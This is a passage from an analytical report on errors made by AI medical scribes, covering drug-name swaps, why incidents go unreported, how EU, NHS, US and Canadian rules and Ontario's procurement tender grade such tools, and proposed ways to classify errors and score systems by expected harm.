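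Other accounts describe types of error without following a particular patient. OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says that clinicians at Kaiser Permanente in California often had to correct notes written by Abridge's scribe. The entry's summary is AI-generated. In an interview with Shryock (2025), in *Are AI scribes safe?*, the nursing researcher Maxim Topaz mentions scribes that recorded physical examinations that never took place. He also warns that a scribe can record a drug the patient has stopped taking as a new prescription.

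Outside medicine, the false warnings of suicidal ideation in British social work records could cause an unnecessary intervention in a family, and the altered testimony that appeal judges noticed in the Indiana trial transcript could affect the outcome of an appeal. An index designed for medication errors has no category for either kind of harm.

### Why a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

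The procarbazine order and the swap reported by Healthwatch England come closest to a case in which software changes a drug name and a patient takes the wrong drug. A person had also chosen the wrong item from a list in the procarbazine case, and a pharmacist stopped the order. Neither is a confirmed case of an AI scribe harming a patient by swapping drug names.

A drug-name error by an AI scribe would be harder to trace than one by a pharmacy. When a pharmacy dispenses hydralazine instead of hydroxyzine, the bottle doesn't match the prescription. If a scribe's error gets into the prescription, the note, prescription and bottle all list hydralazine. The doctor may not remember the right name, and the recording may no longer exist.

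Lambert describes a lawsuit in which a pharmacy dispensed Plendil when a cardiologist had prescribed Isordil. The court could see the cardiologist's bad handwriting, and the damages came to $450,000. If an AI scribe had made the same mistake, its note would have shown the wrong name in clear type.

Even a doctor who discovers the error may not report it as an AI incident, because the doctor has signed the note and the mistake looks like their own. Topaz says legal liability currently falls mostly on clinicians and their organisations, which gives them a reason not to report errors.

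Suppose AI drug swaps had harmed 100 patients, and each case had a 1% chance of someone tracing it to the scribe and publishing it. The chance of seeing no published cases would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If each harmed patient had a 1% chance of appearing in a public report, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that none of 100 harmed patients would appear in one. The 1% is only a guess, but the result shows that when reporting is poor, a lack of reports is weak evidence that no one was harmed.

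The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence that scribes do not often cause deaths or serious injuries. Doctors use them in a very large number of consultations, so if such harm were common, some cases would probably have surfaced. Many wrong words in notes may also cause no harm, because the doctor orders the drug separately and correctly. Rare harm, or mild harm such as a few days of dizziness, could still easily go unnoticed. Researchers could look for it much as Flynn and colleagues did in pharmacies, by comparing recordings of consultations with the signed notes and with the drugs that patients then received.

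## How laws and tenders grade transcription and summarisation

Incident reports arrive too late and are too incomplete to be used to decide which AI scribes should go on sale. Lawmakers therefore mostly assign software to function-based risk tiers in advance, according to what its maker intends it to do. Software that diagnoses cancer usually goes into a high tier, while software that transcribes speech goes into a low one or none. Several of these rules also include a test of how much harm a failure could do, but that test often applies only to software that has already qualified by function.

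### Why regulators grade by function

A regulator can read a product's stated purpose before anyone has used it, but the product's rate of wrong-drug errors may still be unknown after hundreds of test notes. The maker can also work out the product's risk tier before spending money on development. EU lawmakers cared about this predictability when they amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that one of the Act's central definitions had been too unclear for companies to tell whether their products were high-risk.

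Grading by function also spares harmless tools from strict requirements. The same speech recogniser might caption podcasts in one product and record medical consultations in another, and holding the podcast company to medical standards would benefit nobody. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give this as an aim of the Act's rules for products.

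Heavy rules for scribes would also have drawbacks. At a meeting described in the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), Krista Balenko of Canada Health Infoway reported that a national programme had supported more than 11.5 million patient encounters. In an independent evaluation, about 80% of clinicians said their scribe had significantly reduced their mental load. Participants at the meeting generally thought investing too little in healthcare AI was riskier than adopting it more widely, provided safeguards kept pace.

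The main weakness of this approach is that the provider writes the description of the system's intended purpose. The Commission acknowledges that this gives providers a high degree of control over the test, because the evidence is their own instructions, technical documents and sales material. Providers have less control over a test based on failure, which depends on how the system is built and how it can go wrong.

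A simple task can also have serious consequences. Writing down a drug name takes no medical judgement, but a pharmacist may dispense whatever drug is named.

### The EU AI Act and medical devices

The AI Act puts its strictest requirements, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing who is eligible for public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already comes under certain EU safety laws and needs an assessment by an outside body.

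Writing up an ordinary consultation isn't a listed use, so the scribe that wrote "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine" can be high-risk only as a product or part of one. Whether it qualifies depends on the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation.

Under that Regulation, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. General-purpose software is not a device, even if a hospital uses it. For software that does qualify, Rule 11 of the Regulation sets the class:

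| What the software's information is for | Class | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions on diagnosis or treatment that may cause death or irreversible harm to health | III | Yes |
| Decisions that may cause a serious decline in health or lead to surgery | IIb | Yes |
| Other decisions on diagnosis or treatment | IIa | Yes |
| Anything else, apart from monitoring the body | I | Usually no |

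Rule 11 already grades by severity. It looks at the decision that the information supports, not at how clever the software is.

A scribe sold as a source of medication lists for doctors to prescribe from would probably be at least class IIa, which would also make it high-risk under the AI Act. There would be an argument for class IIb, since an unneeded blood-pressure drug could make some patients seriously ill. If the company instead sold the same software as a documentation aid whose drafts a clinician must check, it could argue that the scribe belongs in class I, or that it has no medical purpose and isn't a device at all. Either way, the scribe would avoid both the outside assessment and the high-risk tier. The software would make the same errors however it was sold, and doctors might prescribe from its notes in the same way.

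If classification ignored the stated purpose, any program that stored or displayed a note could end up in class III, even a word processor, because doctors rely on notes for every kind of decision, including doses of chemotherapy. Some limit based on function is necessary, but this one depends heavily on how the maker words the stated purpose.

The high-risk requirements do not yet apply to scribes of any class. The amended Act entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) lists 2 August 2028 as the date when the rules for AI in regulated products start to apply. Until then, a scribe that counts as a medical device must meet only the device rules.

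Those rules may also change. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify the device rules and amend the list of product laws that the AI Act relies on. MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade body, wanted the AI requirements to operate through device law alone, but its *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that lawmakers kept medical technology under the high-risk rules. However, the amended Act allows the Commission to limit particular requirements where device law already gives equal protection.

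### A test based on failure

The July 2026 amendments changed how the AI Act identifies a safety component. Under the new Article 6(1a), AI doesn't qualify if it is used only for aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience unrelated to safety. Companies market AI scribes mainly as time-savers, so a maker might try to rely on this exclusion. But Article 6(1b) overrides it for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

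The Commission's draft guidelines, published two months before the amendments, show how such a test could work. In one example, AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently is meant to save energy, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could cause carbon monoxide to form. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold room or a higher bill. The Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures, but requires the danger to be more than a theoretical possibility.

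A scribe that fills in the drug name inside prescribing software is closer to the first example. Its purpose is convenience, but if it enters the wrong name, a patient could get the wrong drug. If the prescribing software is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the scribe would probably be a safety component and therefore high-risk.

The failure test doesn't cover a separate scribe that isn't a device, because the scribe isn't part of any regulated product. If a doctor reads "hydralazine" in the scribe's note and types it into the prescribing software, the patient faces the same danger as if the software had copied the word, but Article 6(1b) no longer applies.

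### The exemption for procedural and preparatory tasks

Even a system with a sensitive use listed in Annex III can avoid the high-risk tier. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm and meets any one of four conditions. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists them:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a person has already done
- it detects patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment
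- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. Freshfields, another law firm, gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task, and that is much of what a scribe does with a conversation. The AI Act's introductory text gives speech processing as an example of preparatory work, on the grounds that such work has very little influence on the assessment that follows. That may be true of most transcripts, but a transcript that omits a decisive "not" can change the assessment.

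The exemption makes no difference to the hydroxyzine note, because Annex III doesn't cover ordinary consultations. It matters more for records outside medicine. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to summarise interviews with claimants before an official decides who is eligible. One claimant says, "I can't walk without help," and the summary reads "can walk without help." The provider might argue that the exemption applies because its software only prepares the file, but the official could refuse the claim because of that one word.

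The Commission's draft guidelines would make this argument harder to win. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission wants all four conditions read narrowly. The Commission would also deny the exemption to a tool within a larger system if the system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about a person. A transcription tool built into software that scores claims would therefore probably be high-risk, while the same tool sold separately might not be.

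Having a person check the output does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk tier. According to an article on LexBlog, the Commission's reason is that a human check doesn't change what the system is for. Addleshaw Goddard reads the guidelines the same way. But the LexBlog article adds that the kind of human involvement may help a provider show that a task is merely procedural or preparatory. The high-risk rules for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027.

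### NHS England's guidance

NHS England, which runs the English health service, issued guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the guidance directs health organisations to use only scribes registered as class I medical devices with Britain's medicines and devices regulator.

Under the guidance, a tool that only produces a transcript, which a qualified user can easily check and edit, is probably not a medical device, but one that also summarises the conversation with generative AI probably is. The scribe in the hydroxyzine case drafts a note, so it would need registration.

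Class I is the lowest class, and the manufacturers of most Class I software declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. A hospital can find out from the registration who is legally responsible for the scribe, but registration doesn't mean that an outside body has measured how often the scribe records the wrong drug.

English health organisations also have to follow clinical safety standards that take consequences into account. The manufacturer and the organisation using the software each keep a hazard log and rate every hazard by severity and likelihood. A hospital could list "wrong drug recorded" as a severe hazard even though the scribe is in the lowest device class. The likelihood rating would be much harder to defend than the severity rating, which is fairly straightforward, because a small trial provides little evidence about rare errors.

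### American and Canadian rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded several kinds of software from the US legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software for administrative support, such as billing and scheduling. Another covers software for electronic patient records equivalent to a paper chart, provided that health professionals create or review the records, the records are part of certified health software, and the software isn't meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment.

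The record-keeping exclusion probably covers a scribe that only records what the doctor said, if the scribe is part of certified software. Writing "hydralazine" for "hydroxyzine" wouldn't change that, because the exclusion depends on what the software is meant to do. A scribe that suggested a drug would need the exclusion for software that supports clinical decisions, which has its own conditions.

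Congress did provide a safeguard based on severity, which lets the FDA bring record-keeping software back under device law if it finds the software reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The agency has to consider how likely and how severe the harm would be if the software failed, and whether a professional has a reasonable chance to review the information. It must then issue a formal order. The FDA can't use this power on software excluded as administrative. It also needs evidence of likely harm, which is hard to collect when a scribe's error looks like the doctor's own.

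A participant at the C.D. Howe Institute's meeting said AI scribes generally fall outside Canada's federal rules for medical devices. The participant wanted oversight to match a tool's real clinical risk without adding to clinicians' workload.

The table applies the rules to two products that could each put "hydralazine" in the record.

| Rule | Product that only transcribes | Product that drafts the note |
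|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Probably not a device | Depends on the stated purpose |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if it is a device in class IIa or above |
| NHS England's guidance | Probably not a device | At least class I |
| US Cures Act | Not a device if it meets the record-keeping conditions | The same, unless it analyses the record to guide treatment |

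There is some reason to put transcription in the lower tier, because a transcript should contain everything the doctor and patient said, while a summary leaves things out and rewords the rest, which creates more chances for error. But if the recogniser mishears the drug name, the transcription product makes the mistake and the summarisation product only copies it. The error is also no easier to spot in the transcript, because "hydralazine" looks as normal there as it does in the note.

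### Ontario's tender

A buyer can be stricter than the law and test the products itself. Ontario did this, and the doctors who judged the test found serious errors, but their findings counted for little in the scoring.

Supply Ontario, Ontario's procurement agency, set up a list of approved scribes that health professionals can buy at a discount. According to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* (2025), the arrangement runs from 27 April 2025 to 27 April 2028. Professionals can still buy other scribes. In its launch announcement, *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025), Supply Ontario told clinicians that the approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, security and privacy.

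The Auditor General of Ontario, Shelley Spence, examined the process in a report published in May 2026. In the first stage, vendors declared that their products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. In the second, evaluators awarded up to 530 points, and a vendor needed 371, or 70%, to get on the list.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|
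| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 89 |
| Security | 93 | 55 |
| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates and languages | 47 | 43 |
| Business matters, such as training and price | 28 | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 405 |

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Each vendor ran them through its scribe and sent back the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then assessed. All 20 of the vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve had made errors:

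- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Nine made things up, such as a referral for therapy, or a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody had discussed any.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the notes, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are far too few to estimate an error rate, and the 12 wrong drugs may all come from one name that was hard to hear. Spence doesn't name the drugs, so readers can't tell how dangerous the swaps were. The usual problem with a short test is that it misses errors, but in this one most of the products that Supply Ontario then approved recorded the wrong drug.

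The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them, but nothing prevented them from running a recording several times and sending the best note. If a scribe got the drug wrong half the time, a vendor that ran the recording three times would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one note with the right drug. Spence reports this as a risk and doesn't say that any vendor did it. Canada's national programme, by contrast, included live demonstrations.

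The errors had little effect on the outcome because accuracy was worth only 20 points, or 3.8% of the total, and had no minimum score. A vendor with no points for accuracy could still score 510, and it needed only 371. The average approved vendor scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, and would still have passed by 22 points without those 12. Spence points out that a vendor could score zero on accuracy, security and bias controls and still get on the list. By the figures in the table, its maximum would be 407.

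Presence in Ontario mattered much more. A vendor with no points for local presence and full marks for everything else would score 371, the lowest passing score. So a vendor with no ties to the province could miss the list even if its scribe wrote perfect notes. A scribe that got every drug wrong could still pass. A vendor could also lose up to 53 points for asking to change the standard contract, more than twice as many as it could lose for inaccurate notes.

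OntarioMD, one of Supply Ontario's partners, had defended the criteria in June 2025, almost a year before Spence's report came out. Its chief medical officer, Chandi Chandrasena, said in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe VOR program created for Ontario doctors* (2025) that every criterion, including accuracy, had been developed with primary-care physicians. That may explain why the tender tested real notes at all, but not why the results counted for so little.

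Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who research health technology and use scribes themselves, think that coverage of the audit focused too much on hallucinations. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, they argue that the most important finding was that Supply Ontario relied on vendors' own statements without independent checks. That is a fair criticism of the security review, since 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no outside audit report or security certificate. The accuracy failure was different, because Supply Ontario had independent evidence from professionals who had read the notes, but its scoring formula let vendors make up for bad results with points for other things.

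Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejects Spence's conclusions. In CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*, he says that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, that the errors arose only in testing, and that scribes save doctors five to seven hours a week. In CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*, he adds that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing.

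Crawford is right that the audit doesn't show a wrong drug reaching a real patient. The products may also have improved, since the findings cover tools in use up to the summer of 2025. But the test was meant to predict how the scribes would perform in use, and doctors were already using them. Spence said that her own doctor used one during a recent visit, and that she asked the doctor to check the transcript. Review is also a weaker safeguard than Crawford suggests, because doctors miss many errors in drafts. OntarioMD had told doctors to check their notes, but the scribes didn't require them to confirm that they had.

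Spence recommended that future tenders give more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and set a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the higher weights, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough importance. But the mandatory stage relied on vendors' own claims about accuracy. Supply Ontario agreed to consider live demonstrations and to find out whether scribes could require doctors to confirm that they had reviewed the notes.

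Supply Ontario accepted the recommendation on minimum scores. These could matter more than higher weights, because even if accuracy had been worth 100 of the 530 points, a vendor that earned none of those 100 could have scored 430 and passed. But Supply Ontario said the new minimums would be meant to emphasise security and privacy, and it didn't mention accuracy. If the minimums cover only those two areas, a scribe that records the wrong drug in every test could still be approved.

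## A taxonomy based on consequence

A minimum accuracy score would still count a misdated symptom and a wrong drug equally, unless someone first sorted errors by how much harm they could do. Most schemes for classifying AI errors instead sort them by whether the note leaves something out, adds something or gets something wrong. Each of these categories includes both trivial and dangerous errors. A scheme that records consequence separately avoids this problem, but graders need written rules to apply it consistently.

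### What existing schemes sort by

Hose, Handley and colleagues, in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, sort errors by whether they arise in an AI system's input or its output, and then by type. Biro and colleagues used four types of output error in their audit of two scribes:

| Type | Meaning | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Key information is missing | An ear examination with no mention of which ear |
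| Addition | Inappropriate or irrelevant extra information | A drug for flare-ups, when the patient had mentioned no recent ones |
| Wrong output | Incorrect information | Contrast dye linked to the wrong test |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | Correct information that doesn't suit the clinical context | Too much about steroid injections that didn't matter |

Hose and colleagues rated clinical significance separately from error type. They rated 55% of one scribe's 66 errors as low and 45% as moderate. These are almost certainly errors from the audit by Biro and colleagues, since the counts match those for one of its two scribes. They also examined 45 errors in a chatbot's answers to medical questions and rated a quarter of those as high. Omission was the most common type for both systems, so the types alone would not have shown that only the chatbot made errors of high significance.

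In their census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues kept the four types as the top level and added two levels below it. The middle level has 13 categories, and the lowest has 17 groups that software formed by clustering similar descriptions of errors. Some of the middle categories overlap. An invented dose, for example, fits both "dose value", which describes what changed, and "fabrication", which describes how the error arose. The clustering also misfiled the swap of ibuprofen for nifedipine under omission, by grouping it with missing allergies and incomplete medication lists.

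Other schemes have similar overlaps. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a plan for a study of AI-written discharge documents, classes wrong diagnoses, doses, allergies and follow-up plans as factual errors. Therapies that nobody discussed go into another class, so a wrong drug could belong in either. Taylor and colleagues asked doctors about accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and biased language, and added a separate severity score.

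Medication-safety researchers usually sort errors by where they happened, what caused them or what their outcome was. Tsuji and colleagues, for example, sorted wrong-drug errors by how far they got and by how the wrong drug resembled the intended one, while the NCC MERP index sorts errors by outcome.

*AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI. It proposes that hospitals review individual AI failures and record the trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action for each. In one example, a pill bottle is wrongly labelled with instructions to take methotrexate daily instead of weekly, a mistake that can be fatal. The AI system accepts the label and recommends an unsafe refill. The corrective actions include an automatic check on dosing frequency. The scheme suits a hospital that wants to fix causes. The case report form covers potential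 harm, but none of the four headings grades it, so a hospital can't use them to pick out the most dangerous errors from a long list.

### Form is a poor guide to consequence

"Wrong output" covers a note that gives the wrong year for a symptom. It also covers the transcript in which Dragon Medical One wrote Xarelto, an anticoagulant, instead of a drug for stomach acid. Fox and colleagues graded their verified findings by consequence, and "critical" meant that the error could plausibly change a patient's care or create a safety risk. These are the groups they placed under wrong output:

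| Group | Findings graded | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Invented year for a vague date | 21 | 2 (10%) |
| "Yesterday" or similar turned into a calendar date | 44 | 12 (27%) |
| Wrong relative in the family history | 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Distorted diabetes test results | 21 | 16 (76%) |
| False denial of swelling or redness | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Planned test recorded as done | 31 | 30 (97%) |
| Options recorded as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 14 (100%) |
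| Urgent warning reduced to routine follow-up | 10 | 10 (100%) |

The exact percentages are unreliable, because the same error can count more than once and some groups come from very few consultations (all the invented years came from two). But the percentages range very widely, and the share of critical findings also varies among omissions. Of the 53 findings in which a note left out the doctor's stated diagnosis, 52 were critical, compared with six of the 16 about missing instructions on time off work.

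An error's form gives some indication of its severity. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) ran eight consultations with actors through seven AI scribes. Four doctors rated the severity of each error from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (fatal). The average rating was at least 4 for 18.8% of hallucinations, 17.6% of factual inaccuracies and 5.3% of omissions.

Hallucinations were more than three times as likely as omissions to be severe, though about four in five hallucinations were not severe. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors, so they still accounted for 60% of the severe ones. A reviewer who looked only for hallucinations, because they are the most dangerous on average, would miss most of the severe errors.

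### Four separate fields

The scheme below combines these earlier ones with a method from engineering. Nobody has tested the combination as a whole. The scheme labels each error by the item changed, the mechanism, the salience and the consequence.

The item changed is the detail that is now wrong in the record. It can be a drug, a dose, a unit, a negation, a side of the body, an allergy, a person's identity, or whether something was done or only planned. Anything else, such as a date, goes under "other". Most of these items come from the categories and severity rubric of Fox and colleagues, while the drug and the unit come from research on medication errors and speech recognition. Separating the item from the mechanism also makes it possible to classify the error involving a thumb splint that a clinician proposed and immediately rejected. That error fitted none of the census's categories,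 but here it belongs under "done or only planned".

The mechanism describes how the error arose. It has two parts, the form of the error, such as a substitution, omission or fabrication, and the stage where it arose, which is the speech recogniser, the language model or unknown. This follows Hose and colleagues, who divide errors by type and stage. "Unknown" will be common, because a finished note often doesn't show which component made the mistake. Mui and colleagues recommend completing a review even when technical records are missing, and noting the gap as a limitation.

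The idea of rating errors by salience comes from failure mode and effects analysis. Engineers use this method to list the ways a process can fail and rate each for frequency, severity and likelihood of going unnoticed. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) describes a version for medical AI. Its scale for failures going unnoticed runs from a chance of less than 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 5. Doctors missed about two-thirds of the planted errors in AI-drafted messages, so many errors in notes would be at the top of that scale. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to AI-written discharge summaries. It lists 14 kinds of failure and uses separate five-point scales for frequency, severity and detectability.

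Three levels of salience (low, medium and high) are enough to sort errors at first. But graders who already know about an error may find it obvious. A fairer test would be to give the note, without the recording, to readers who don't know where the error is, and count how many mark it.

The consequence is what could follow if nobody corrected the error. The grades come from the written rubric that Fox and colleagues published with their study of LLM judges. It asks these questions in order:

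1. Would a competent GP, or the next clinician to read the note, plausibly do something different because of the error? If so, it is critical.
2. If not, does the error remove a safeguard or create a hidden risk, as a missing allergy would? If so, it is also critical.
3. If not, does the error materially weaken the note as a record? If so, it is "supporting", the middle grade.
4. Otherwise, it is peripheral.

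A grader who can't decide between two grades chooses the lower one.

The rubric separates important errors from unimportant ones better than it identifies the worst. Its examples of critical errors include any wrong drug, dose, frequency or duration, so halving a dose of paracetamol gets the same grade as inventing an aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain. In the census, 476 of the 617 graded findings were critical, partly because earlier steps had removed most of the trivial ones. Draper and colleagues use a finer scale, which separates fatal errors from those that delay a diagnosis or affect treatment. Splitting the rubric's top grade similarly would help, but someone would first have to check that graders could agree on the split.

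### Six errors classified

The hydroxyzine and insulin errors below are invented. The others come from a hospital record, an American trial transcript and the census. The salience ratings are estimates.

| Error | Item changed | Mechanism | Salience | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydralazine 25 mg instead of hydroxyzine 25 mg | Drug | Substitution by the recogniser | Low | Critical |
| Insulin glargine 100 units instead of 10 | Dose | Substitution by the recogniser | Medium | Critical |
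| "Demyelination" instead of "null demyelination" | Negation | Omission, stage unknown | Low | Critical |
| Aspirin allergy recorded from an inaudible answer, in a patient with chest pain | Allergy | Fabrication, stage unknown | Low | Critical |
| "December 2025" instead of "last December" | Other (date) | Fabrication, stage unknown | Low | Supporting |
| Prosecution's closing argument attributed to the trial court | Identity | Wrong speaker label, probably by the recogniser | High | Critical |

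The four-type scheme would group the hydroxyzine, insulin and date errors as wrong output. With separate fields, a reviewer can search for errors that are critical and hard to notice, and would find the drug swap, the lost "null" and the false allergy. The invented year is also hard to notice, but it would rarely affect treatment. The insulin error has medium salience because 100 units is a large dose that many doctors would question, although some patients need that much.

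The court error is serious but easy to spot, because judges don't make closing arguments for the prosecution. Grading it requires a small change to the rubric, so that graders consider what an appeal judge would do rather than what a clinician would do. An appeal judge who believed the transcript might conclude that the trial court had taken sides.

### Can graders agree?

A consequence grade is of little use if it depends mainly on who assigns it. Fox and colleagues first had two language models grade the importance of 171 details from consultations without a rubric. The models agreed on 66% of the details, but about 59% agreement would be expected by chance, so kappa was only 0.177 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31). Most of the disagreement was in one direction, with one model grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other graded supporting. When two models used the written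 rubric on 683 details, kappa rose to 0.662 (0.59 to 0.73).

The comparison is imperfect because the rubric wasn't the only change. The models used without the rubric were successive versions from one family, while those used with it were from different families. The details also differed, and the test without the rubric was harder because it matched details from separately written lists. When Fox and colleagues used the harder design with the rubric, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, so the rubric probably explains most, but not all, of the improvement.

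Models can also agree on grades that are wrong. The rubric made the models grade more severely. On 472 of the details, one model family graded 64% as critical with the rubric and 51% without it.

Two clinicians then graded errors without seeing the rubric grades that the models had assigned:

| Grader | Material | Same grade as the models | More severe | Less severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor who co-wrote the study | 20 facts from test notes | 14 | 2 | 4 |
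| Same doctor | 20 census findings | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Independent clinician | 12 census findings | 9 | 0 | 3 |

Fox and colleagues emphasise that the clinicians matched 25 of the 32 grades for census findings (78%) and were within one grade on the rest, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Only one of the 617 graded findings in the census was peripheral, so there was almost no chance of a two-grade difference. And since 77% of the findings were critical, answering "critical" every time would have matched about as often as the clinicians did.

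The 20 facts from test notes are a better check, because Fox and colleagues chose them to include all three grades. The doctor matched 14 of them, with a kappa of 0.63 when near-misses earned partial credit. The confidence interval was wide (0.32 to 0.86), and the doctor had also written the rubric.

Graders also have to agree that something is an error before they can classify it. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged documentation errors were real. The clinicians' agreement was only 0.24 on a scale similar to kappa.

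There is less evidence on the other fields. Two clinicians who used the scheme by Mui and colleagues agreed on all 20 classifications, but they classified only five cases and had both helped to write the scheme. Bednarczyk and colleagues had reviewers label 36 discharge summaries over two rounds. Agreement improved between rounds and became good for both severity and detectability, which suggests that practice helps. But the summaries covered only four patients, so some of the improvement may have come from reviewers getting to know the cases.

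### When severity depends on the patient

The same error can harm one patient and not another. Unneeded hydralazine might make a healthy adult dizzy but cause a frail person to fall and break a hip. A wrongly recorded aspirin allergy matters much more to a patient with chest pain than to one with a sprained ankle. Mui and colleagues add that the risk from the same AI output can depend on the clinical workflow, the user's expertise and whether anyone can check it.

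This is a good reason not to give every wrong dose, or every swap of the same two drugs, a fixed grade. It is a weaker objection to grading individual errors, because a grader who has the transcript knows a lot about the patient. The rubric's examples take account of such details. For instance, leaving out a patient's denial of heart disease symptoms is a critical error if the doctor treated the chest pain as a muscle problem because the patient had no such symptoms. Graders should see the whole consultation and write down which facts about the patient decided the grade.

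Graders also need to know what the document is for. A wrong drug name in a prescription is more likely to reach the patient than the same error in a letter about an old illness. A pharmacist's check, by contrast, doesn't affect the grade, because it only makes correction more likely.

A buyer comparing scribes can't know which patients an error will affect, but could grade the same error for a healthy adult, a child and a frail older person who takes several drugs, then report the range. Hospitals already do something cruder when they use ISMP's list of high-alert medications to identify drugs that need extra care, whoever the patient is.

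## Scoring systems by expected harm

A consequence grade shows how bad a single error is. To compare two AI scribes, a buyer also needs to know how often each kind of error occurs and how often it gets past the clinician. Expected harm combines the three. For each type of error, let r be the number of errors per 1,000 notes, u the chance that an error goes unnoticed, and w its severity weight:

Expected harm = r₁u₁w₁ + r₂u₂w₂ + … + rₖuₖwₖ

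Weights set how much each type of error counts relative to the others. If a misdated symptom has a weight of 1 and a wrong drug 24, one wrong drug counts as much as 24 misdated symptoms. Graders assign severity as if nobody will correct the error, and u then adjusts for the chance that somebody will. Strictly, u should be the chance that the error stays in the record, because a doctor may notice a wrong year and leave it uncorrected.

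### Why ranks don't multiply

Engineers make a similar calculation in failure mode and effects analysis, where they multiply a failure's ratings for frequency, severity and difficulty of detection to get a "risk priority number". A well-known fault of this method is that the ratings are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but it may be twice as bad or a hundred times as bad.

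In this invented example, two errors get the same risk priority number on five-point scales:

| | Wrong drug | Misdated symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Rank 1 (1 per 1,000 notes) | Rank 5 (400 per 1,000 notes) |
| Chance of going unnoticed | Rank 4 (50%) | Rank 2 (10%) |
| Severity | Rank 5 (weight 400) | Rank 2 (weight 2) |
| Product of the ranks | 20 | 20 |
| Expected harm | 200 | 80 |

The misdated symptom is 400 times as common as the wrong drug, but its frequency rank is only five times as high. The same ranks could also represent different values that make the misdated symptom the bigger problem.

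*Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* rates the risks of medical chatbots from 0 to 10, giving equal weight to frequency and severity. False or outdated medical content scores 8 for patients and 7 for clinicians. According to the paper, the scores are ordinal and meant only for setting priorities, so they rank this risk higher for patients without measuring how much higher.

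Ranks are enough to decide which hazard to discuss first, but adding up harm across hundreds of errors requires actual rates and probabilities, and weights whose ratios somebody is willing to defend.

### Two systems compared

Two invented scribes make these errors per 1,000 notes:

| | Minor | Moderate | Severe | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 400 | 20 | 10 | 430 |
| System B | 900 | 20 | 1 | 921 |

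With weights of 1, 8 and 24, and no discount for errors that clinicians catch, A scores 400 + 160 + 240 = 800 and B scores 900 + 160 + 24 = 1,084. Lower scores are better, so A ranks above B even though it makes ten times as many severe errors.

B makes 500 more minor errors than A but nine fewer severe ones, so its expected harm is lower only if one severe error does more harm than about 56 minor ones (500/9).

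If 20% of minor errors, 50% of moderate errors and 80% of severe errors go unnoticed, A's score falls to 80 + 80 + 192 = 352 and B's to 180 + 80 + 19 = 279, so B now does better. The two systems tie at a severe weight of about 14, down from 56.

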